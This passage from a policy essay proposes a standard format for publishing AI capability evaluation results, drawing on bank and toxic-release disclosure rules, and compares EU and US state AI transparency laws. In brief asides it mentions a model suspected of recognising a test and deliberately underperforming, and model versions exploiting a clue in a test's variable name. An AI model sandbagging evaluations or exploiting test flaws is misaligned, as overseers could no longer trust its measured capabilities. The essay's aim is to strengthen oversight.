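Banks must also explain what they leave out. A bank that omits figures because they are too small to matter must explain the omission, describe the excluded holdings, and report their total risk-weighted assets (the measure that determines how much capital a bank needs). If a bank withholds a confidential item, it must say so, give the reason, and publish more general information on the same subject. The Basel Committee also requires banks to explain important changes since earlier reports and to have a senior officer attest in writing that the bank prepared the figures under its agreed controls.

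Some evidence suggests that the templates helped. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, examined the reports of 12 large banks, mostly for the end of 2018, and found that common formats had made them more consistent and easier to compare (EBA, 2020). An EBA report covered by Investment Executive also found that disclosures with a standard format had become more consistent, while problems continued where there was none. This contrast makes it more likely that the formats caused the improvement, though the EBA was partly judging its own guidelines. Neither finding shows whether banks had been dropping detail to avoid scrutiny.

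The EBA found that, even with the templates, some of the 12 banks omitted information without giving the required explanation. Some reports were hard to find, and figures in different templates didn't always agree. A reporting format therefore needs someone to check that banks follow it.

EBA's *Peer Review on Pillar 3 Disclosures* (2026) looked at the people who are supposed to do the checking. It rated six supervisors on four measures, covering the two years to June 2025. The supervisors in Italy and Portugal got the top rating on all four, and those in France and at the European Central Bank (ECB) did nearly as well. Poland's was "partially applied" on all four. Sweden's was "not applied" on three, because it had no specific process for regularly checking whether banks complied. The Swedish supervisor considered non-compliance a minor risk to financial stability and used its staff elsewhere.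 (Swedish banks must also publish detailed capital figures in their audited accounts, so readers may have lost less than the rating suggests.)

Each year the ECB compares banks' published figures with the figures they reported to supervisors and asks banks to correct any differences, according to Raiffeisen Bank International's *Pillar 3 of the Basel Framework*. In January 2026 large banks also began submitting their reports to a single public database, according to Cyprus Mail's *New digital tool allows comparison of prudential data across EU banks* (2026). A forensic test needs many comparable figures, so a database like this could save a tester months of work.

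### A form that allows bands

The US Toxics Release Inventory shows what can go wrong when the format itself permits coarse figures. Industrial sites use it to report how much of each listed chemical they release in a year. For most chemicals, EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026) allow a site to report a release below 1,000 pounds either as a number or as a code. Code A means 1 to 10 pounds, B means 11 to 499, and C means 500 to 999. (The EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency.)

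Some tools that the public uses to read the data convert each code to roughly the middle of its range, so code B appears as 250 pounds. A site that released 400 pounds can therefore look cleaner by reporting the code, while a site that released 100 pounds looks cleaner with the exact number. Suppose releases are spread evenly from 11 to 499 pounds and every site picks whichever option makes it look cleaner. The public would then see an average of about 191 pounds, when the true average is 255. If every site had to use the code, the public would see an average of 250. There is no evidence here that sites choose this way, but the form allows it.

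The EPA has gradually restricted this option. In 1999 it banned the codes for releases of chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. The EPA's *Changes to Reporting Requirements for Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2023) extended the ban to PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The agency reasoned that the ends of a range may be far from the real estimate, which matters when even small amounts cause concern. Many reported PFAS releases were below 1,000 pounds, so sites could use the codes for the results the EPA most wanted to see.

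The 2023 rule also stopped sites from reporting PFAS on a short form that contained no release figures. Sites had used it for 9 of 93 PFAS reports for 2020 and 9 of 87 for 2021. The EPA forecast that the whole rule would produce between 623 and 2,015 extra full reports a year, but that doesn't measure how much detail the rule recovered.

A regulator can also make its own format less informative. The 2006 edition of the EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* announced a "Burden Reduction Rule" that let more sites use the short form, even for persistent chemicals. By 2023 the EPA had again barred nearly all use of the short form for those chemicals. A researcher who compares reports across those years has to account for changes in the form as well as in what sites chose to reveal.

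### A form for AI capability results

Reporting earnings to a third decimal place reduces the gain from nudging them, because much of that gain comes from rounding. Extra decimals don't reduce the gain for an AI developer that scores 49%, because the costly safeguards start at 50% however precisely it reports its score. A regulator could reduce that gain by phasing in the safeguards. If crossing 50% costs a developer $10 million, replacing that threshold with five equal steps between 40% and 60% would mean each step cost $2 million. But this would also create five points at which a developer could gain by nudging its score. A reporting format is meant to keep the evidence of nudging visible, and it leaves the developer's gain unchanged.

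The format proposed here has seven fields for each evaluation. The table fills them in for the developer whose model answered 49 of 100 biology questions correctly. The dates, refusals and earlier scores are invented.

| Field | Entry in the example | Evasive move that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| List of evaluations | Test 1 of 3, on a list filed on 1 May | Dropping a whole test because of its result |
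| Successes and attempts | 49 correct, 47 wrong, 4 refused, 100 attempted | Publishing a band, a verdict or a rounded percentage |
| Number of runs | 1 run on 12 May, none discarded | Publishing only the lowest of several runs |
| Interval | 39% to 59% | Citing uncertainty as a reason to publish only a verdict |
| Threshold and date | 50 correct, with refusals counted as wrong, set on 3 February | Raising the threshold after seeing the score |
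| Changes since the last model | New grader. The last model got 41 with the old grader and 44 with the new one | Making scores impossible to compare over time |
| Reason for any blank | No blanks | Leaving out a figure without comment |

STREAM already covers much of this information. A fixed form would add standard units and positions, so readers could compare cards quickly and see what was missing.

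The developer should file its list of tests with an outsider before it runs any of them on the model it plans to release. A list written just before release is too late, because the developer already knows the results by then. In the earlier example, the developer scored 49%, 30% and 62% on three tests and published only the first two scores. If all three tests had been on the list, it would have had to report the 62% or explain why it left that entry blank. The developer could still add tests later, but the form should mark them as late additions.

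Some tests turn out to be faulty, like the protein test in which some versions of Astra found a clue in a variable's name. The developer should still report the score and describe the fault. If it could delete faulty tests from the list, it would have a reason to look for faults only in tests with unwelcome results.

**Reporting successes and attempts** as whole numbers avoids arguments about rounding, and a reader can convert them into any percentage or band. A reader can also apply a different rule for refusals. If the four refusals in the example counted as correct, as in OpenAI's cautious method, the model would score 53 and cross the threshold. The form should also count attempts that involved cheating separately, because METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored them.

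The entry should cover every run, including runs with other tools or settings. Suppose the developer had run the test three times and got 49, 53 and 54 correct answers. The total would be 156 out of 300, or 52%, but the developer could stay below the threshold by publishing only the first run. Reporting every run would also expose a developer that always publishes the lower of two scores, which a bunching test can miss.

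All developers should calculate the interval with the same formula, or some will choose one that gives conveniently wide intervals. In the example, the interval extends well past 50%, so readers can see that "below threshold" accurately describes the score but is weakly supported as a claim about the model's ability.

**Threshold and date.** The entry should include how refusals are counted, because otherwise a developer could keep the threshold at 50 but change what counts as a correct answer. Dates would be useful for tests like the three new ones in OpenAI's Astra card, where OpenAI first published the thresholds alongside the scores. Readers would then know whether OpenAI had set the thresholds before it had the results.

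A developer that changes a test or its grading should run the previous model under both the old and new rules. In the example, the new grader added three points to the old model's score, so readers can attribute about three points of the apparent rise from 41 to 49 to the grader, and the rest to the new model or to chance.

**Blanks.** The toxic-release form usefully distinguishes "NA" from zero. A site enters "NA" for underground wells if it has none, and zero if a release was possible but the amount rounded to zero. A capability form needs similar codes for tests the developer never ran, tests it didn't finish, faulty tests, and figures it withheld for security or commercial reasons. EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Reporting (Form R)* includes "other reason(s)" among the codes sites use to revise old figures. A capability form should require a written explanation with a code like that, or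 developers might use it for everything.

### Objections to the form

Developers may object that some details, such as a breakdown of which steps a model can perform, would help attackers. For such results, the developer could give the full figures to a regulator and publish a coarser version. Sites that claim a trade secret in the toxic-release system already do something similar. They file both a complete report and a censored one, according to EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions*.

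The rule for the public version has to be fixed before the developer knows the score. For example, the developer might have to publish all results on a certain kind of test in bands of five that start at the threshold. The regulator would see 49 and the public would see "45 to 49", which is enough for a bunching test. If the developer could decide afterwards when to use a band, it would have the same option as the site that released 400 pounds. The regulator should also compare the two versions, as the ECB does with banks. Because it would hold the exact figures, it could check whether a developer claims security reasons mostly for scores near a threshold.

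Another objection is that new evaluations won't fit the form. Some of Astra's biology results are measures such as 0.528, not counts of correct answers, and OpenAI's experts judged its hacking ability partly by having it attack a real browser. The banking rules suggest a fixed layout for tests that many developers run and a flexible one, with the same level of detail, for new tests. For an attack on real software, the developer could report how many targets the model attacked, how many it broke into, how long it took and what help it had. These reports would be harder to compare across companies, and a developer might call an ordinary test new to avoid the fixed layout. A regulator could limit this by moving a test to the fixed layout once a developer has used it for two models.

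Once the format is fixed, developers may also switch to tests of dangerous abilities on which their models score lower. Suppose the developer replaces its biology test with one on which the same model gets 30 out of 100, and keeps the threshold at 50. The model now looks far from dangerous, though it hasn't changed. Because the form requires results on both tests for the same model, readers would see that it scored 19 points lower on the new test and could ask why the threshold hadn't fallen. To prevent the switch rather than just reveal it, a regulator would have to choose some of the tests itself.

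"49 out of 100" is an exact count of the questions the model answered correctly, even if the test is small, and the interval shows how little this result reveals about the model's general ability. Critics' concern about false precision applies more to figures that developers have to estimate, such as how much AI speeds up research. Miller and Bahnson had a similar concern about earnings, which also depend on estimates. For estimated releases, the EPA generally asks for no more than two significant figures, but wants more if the underlying data support them. It also asks each site to say whether its figure comes from monitoring, a calculation or another method. A developer could do the same for its estimates.

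Detailed forms would also take time and money to complete. The EPA estimates that each response to its toxic-release form takes 22 to 36 hours. If a capability form took as long for each evaluation, a card with 20 evaluations would need 440 to 720 hours of work. For the PFAS rule, the EPA estimates about $5,300 for each extra report in the first year and about $2,500 in later years. Most public comments on the EPA's burden estimates argued that they were too low, so the actual burden may be higher. A developer should already have its counts, runs and thresholds on file, so the main new expense would be rerunning the previous model whenever a test changes. That expense could be substantial for tests that take weeks, so a regulator might accept a rerun on a random sample of the tasks.

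### Moves that no format can block

A developer that stops trying to raise a score once it reaches 49% can still fill in every field of a reporting form truthfully. Even if the form required the tools used and the hours spent, a reader wouldn't know what a more determined tester would have found. The same is true if the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, as one blogger suspects of GPT-6.2 Astra.

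A format also cannot reveal a test that was left off the list. A developer could try a test informally on an early version of its model, see a score of 62%, and leave the test off. Letting outsiders add tests to the list would make this harder, but they would have to think of the right ones.

The form also depends on honest entries. A developer could invent a count or backdate a threshold from June to February. Filing the list and thresholds with an outsider prevents false dates, and requiring a senior officer's signature might deter an executive from reporting a false count. Because a ban on vague reports can push some developers back towards nudging, the regulator also needs to run forensic tests on the figures and repeat some of the evaluations itself.

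## What do current AI laws and codes force developers to publish?

The developer whose model scored 49% could probably comply with the main AI laws in Europe and the United States without publishing that figure. The European Union's code of practice calls for AI developers to report the full result, but to a regulator. California, New York and Illinois require a public summary but don't specify which figures it must contain.

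### Who has to report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can meet the duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, although the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may show compliance in other ways. The relevant part of the code is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who led its drafting assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

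The three state laws start at 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many, and require test results only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers of equally large models must publish facts such as the release date and intended uses, but not test results. California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's note to clients, describes the Illinois law as largely modelled on the other two, with the important addition of yearly outside audits.

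### What the EU regulator receives

A developer that follows the EU code sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". Those risks include help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The developer must also explain how it ran and graded each test, how it tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human scores, where available. Much of this matches STREAM, the voluntary reporting standard.

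The word "all" makes selective reporting harder. A developer whose model scored 49%, 30% and 62% on three biology tests couldn't leave out the 62% unless it argued that the third test was irrelevant, which would be hard if the three tests measured the same danger.

The developer must add at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five examples show what the questions are like, which none of the three system cards from 2025 did, but they are too few to confirm a score. On a 100-question test, a model that gets 49 right and one that gets 60 right would each have two or three correct answers among the five about 60% of the time.

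The chapter's list of what goes in the report doesn't mention decimal places, the number of correct answers or a margin of error, so a developer could try to report a result as "45 to 50%". It would gain little, because it must also keep a detailed description of its evaluations and their results for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office on request.

Developers may redact the AI Office's copy of the report only where national security law requires it. They can deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith. In the meantime, they must send an interim report that justifies releasing the model, but it doesn't have to include the test results. The AI Office may therefore lack those results for about three weeks while the model is already on sale.

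The chapter also requires a safety margin that allows for tests failing to draw out everything the model can do. If the developer in the example set its margin at five points, it would treat any score of 45% or more as reaching the 50% threshold, so a score of 49% would trigger the costly safeguards. But the developer proposes its own margin. The margin also moves the point where nudging a score helps the developer from just below 50% to just below 45%, so a forensic tester who didn't know about it would look for nudging in the wrong place.

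With exact results from every company that signed the code, the AI Office could run the bunching test that outsiders can't. It might still struggle to collect enough results close to a threshold from so few companies, and it would need staff to do the work. When the Commission published the code, the experts who had led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and described its staff as constantly facing urgent deadlines. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover developers' submissions, so the public might never see the data behind such a test.

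### What reaches the public in the EU

Developers have to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary includes "high-level descriptions" of the results, and the developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Reporting a result only as "below threshold" would seem to be enough. If the model is at least as safe as a reference model that meets the code's conditions, the developer doesn't have to publish a summary.

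The AI Act makes developers publish a summary of their training data on an official template, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but the code's safety chapter has no equivalent template for test results.

Outside testers could fill part of the gap. After release, a developer normally has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided they follow rules on matters such as user data and security flaws. It also may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. These evaluators are in a stronger position than METR was with GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could block some of its conclusions. If they publish a score of 55% for the same model,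 readers will learn a detail that the developer's "below threshold" left out.

### Public summaries in three states

In California, a large developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model. According to the copy of the law in the online archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the report must include "summaries" of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. A system card that covers these points is enough. The law encourages, but doesn't require, developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice.

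The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law have almost the same list. None of the three laws defines "summary" or requires developers to publish the number of questions, a margin of error or the score that would have counted as a warning. OpenAI's Astra card gives exact biology scores and thresholds, which is much more detail than any of the laws requires.

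Lawmakers in both California and New York declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective" reporting was necessary, but they made the reporting mandatory without standardising the results. New York does let its regulator prescribe a form for a separate statement of each large developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer that operates in the state without a current statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

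Amendments made both laws less demanding. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists changes that simplified the disclosure requirements and removed the requirement to publish risk assessments of models that developers use only internally. Developers now send confidential summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then brought the act into line with California's law, which is no more specific about test results.

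All three states let developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This resembles the banking rule on confidential items. But the duty to explain probably applies only to text that the developer blacks out, so a developer that writes "below threshold" and never includes the 49% score would have no redaction to explain.

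### What Illinois adds

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would save a forensic tester a lot of copying, but it wouldn't make the results any more detailed, because "below threshold" is as machine-readable as "49 out of 100".

From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and public reports. A safety framework is the document in which a developer explains how it sets thresholds and manages catastrophic risks. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the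 developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises or take no notes.

An auditor could therefore see the 49% score. It doesn't have to repeat the biology test or judge whether the developer tried hard enough to raise the score. Its report covers compliance, internal controls and the audit's own methods. One of the rules it checks is the law's ban on misleading statements, so it should compare the developer's public verdict with the score behind it. A competent auditor ought to object if the developer described 49% as "far below" a threshold of 50%, but would have less reason to object to "below threshold", which is true.

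In Illinois, the developer publishes a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, and state officials also receive the redacted copy. In the EU, by contrast, the regulator sees the full results and the public may see nothing.

Here is where the score would have to go under each set of rules:

| Rules | What the public must receive | What an authority or auditor receives |
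|---|---|---|
| EU code | A high-level description such as "below threshold", or nothing if publication isn't necessary | The AI Office receives the 49%, the methods and five sample answers |
| California | A summary such as "below threshold" | Nothing more about this test, though the state receives summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York | The same as in California | The same as in California, unless the regulator adopts further rules |
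| Illinois | The same summary in machine-readable form, and a redacted audit report from 2028 | The auditor can see the 49% if it needs to, and the state receives the redacted audit report |

### Thresholds and ranges

Thresholds belong in the safety framework, which all three states require large developers to publish (in Illinois, only from 2028). A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

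Suppose the model scores 52% and the developer then raises its threshold from 50% to 55%. If the framework contained the old number, there would be a public record of the change, though perhaps not until a month after the model's release. But many thresholds aren't stated as numbers in the framework. A developer that defines its levels in words, as OpenAI does, could argue that changing an indicative test score doesn't materially change the framework. The EU code calls for a dated log of every change to the framework, but the public may receive only a summarised version.

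The EU code also lets developers express risk as ranges. They have to estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is, in numbers or words. The code's examples include "moderate", "critical" and a grid with entries of the form "X-Y%" for probability and "X-Y EUR" for damage.

Ranges are sensible for a quantity that nobody can measure directly, but the code's example doesn't fix where they begin and end. A developer that accepts a risk of up to 5%, and whose best estimate is 4%, could report "1 to 5%", which is within its limit, or "3 to 8%", which isn't. Another developer with the same estimate might report "0 to 10%". Readers couldn't then compare the two developers' estimates, or count how many estimates fell just inside a limit.

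The format seems meant to help one regulator judge whether one model's risks are acceptable. A range may be precise enough for that, though not for a forensic test. The AI Office can still run forensic tests on measured scores, because it receives those separately, but a member of the public who saw only the ranges could not.

### Why a ban on false statements isn't enough

All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. If a model scored 52%, publishing "49%" would break the rule unless the exception applied. The ban doesn't cover reporting a score of 49% as "below threshold", because that statement is true.

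The word "misleading" does cover some vague reports. If a model scored 49%, 30% and 62% on three biology tests, each with a threshold of 50%, its developer would be in trouble for announcing that "our model stayed below the threshold in biology testing", even though the statement is true of two of the tests. "The model cannot help build a weapon" would also be a risky claim after a score of 49 out of 100, because the margin of error extends well above 50. A careful lawyer would avoid both sentences and write something narrower or vaguer.

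For an honest developer, the ban makes vagueness only slightly safer than precision. If each published figure or verdict had a 1% chance of containing a mistake, a card with 100 figures would have a 63% chance of containing at least one, compared with about 10% for a card with ten verdicts. But a typing error is rarely material, and the good-faith exception should cover most other mistakes.

The effect is larger for a developer with something to hide. In the earlier example, the reporter lost 20 if caught nudging, and vagueness was better than nudging once the chance of detection passed 15%. If a court would treat the nudged figure as misleading, and the fine raised that loss to 30, vagueness would be the better choice once the chance passed 10%. The fine wouldn't affect the choice between vagueness and honesty, because it applies to neither. On its own, a ban on false statements can therefore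 lead some developers to replace manipulated figures with vague ones, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to publish a bad result in full.

That may still be an improvement, since a vague but true statement is probably better for readers than a false number. But it means the ban needs a second rule that makes leaving out the figure a violation.

The state laws also encourage vagueness earlier, when developers write their frameworks, because they penalise large developers that don't comply with their own frameworks. A breach of the promise "we will apply stricter safeguards at 50 correct answers out of 100" is much easier to prove than a breach of a promise to act "when evidence suggests a meaningful increase in risk". The same rule would require a developer to publish exact scores if its framework promised them, so a cautious company has good reason to keep the right to summarise, as OpenAI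 does.

### If a figure is missing

In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. California's committee analysis puts the state's maximum at $1 million, cut from $10 million in an earlier version. For a company that barely qualifies as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. If crossing the threshold would cost the developer $10 million in safeguards, as in the previous section's example, a first fine wouldn't outweigh the saving even if detection were certain, though bad publicity might matter more.

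These penalties apply to a developer that doesn't publish a "compliant document". A system card with a one-line verdict may well be compliant, so a developer could be penalized much more easily for publishing no report than for leaving out a score.

The AI Office can ask for further samples and documentation, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls. The AI Office can also ask the developer directly about any gap in its Model Report, because it knows the developer should have included every relevant result.

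New York has the most direct route to a stricter format for what developers publish. The RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and authorises it to write rules. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The act's examples, such as information after a serious incident, don't include test scores, but the list is open-ended. Developers might dispute how far the power goes.

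California's yearly review, which starts in 2027, deals with which models and developers the law should cover, not with what developers report. Illinois officials can recommend changes to their law in an annual report, but the first isn't due until 2029. New York's office could act sooner by requiring the number of correct answers, the number of attempts and the threshold for each test. A report that left out any of these figures would then not comply, and the existing fines should apply.
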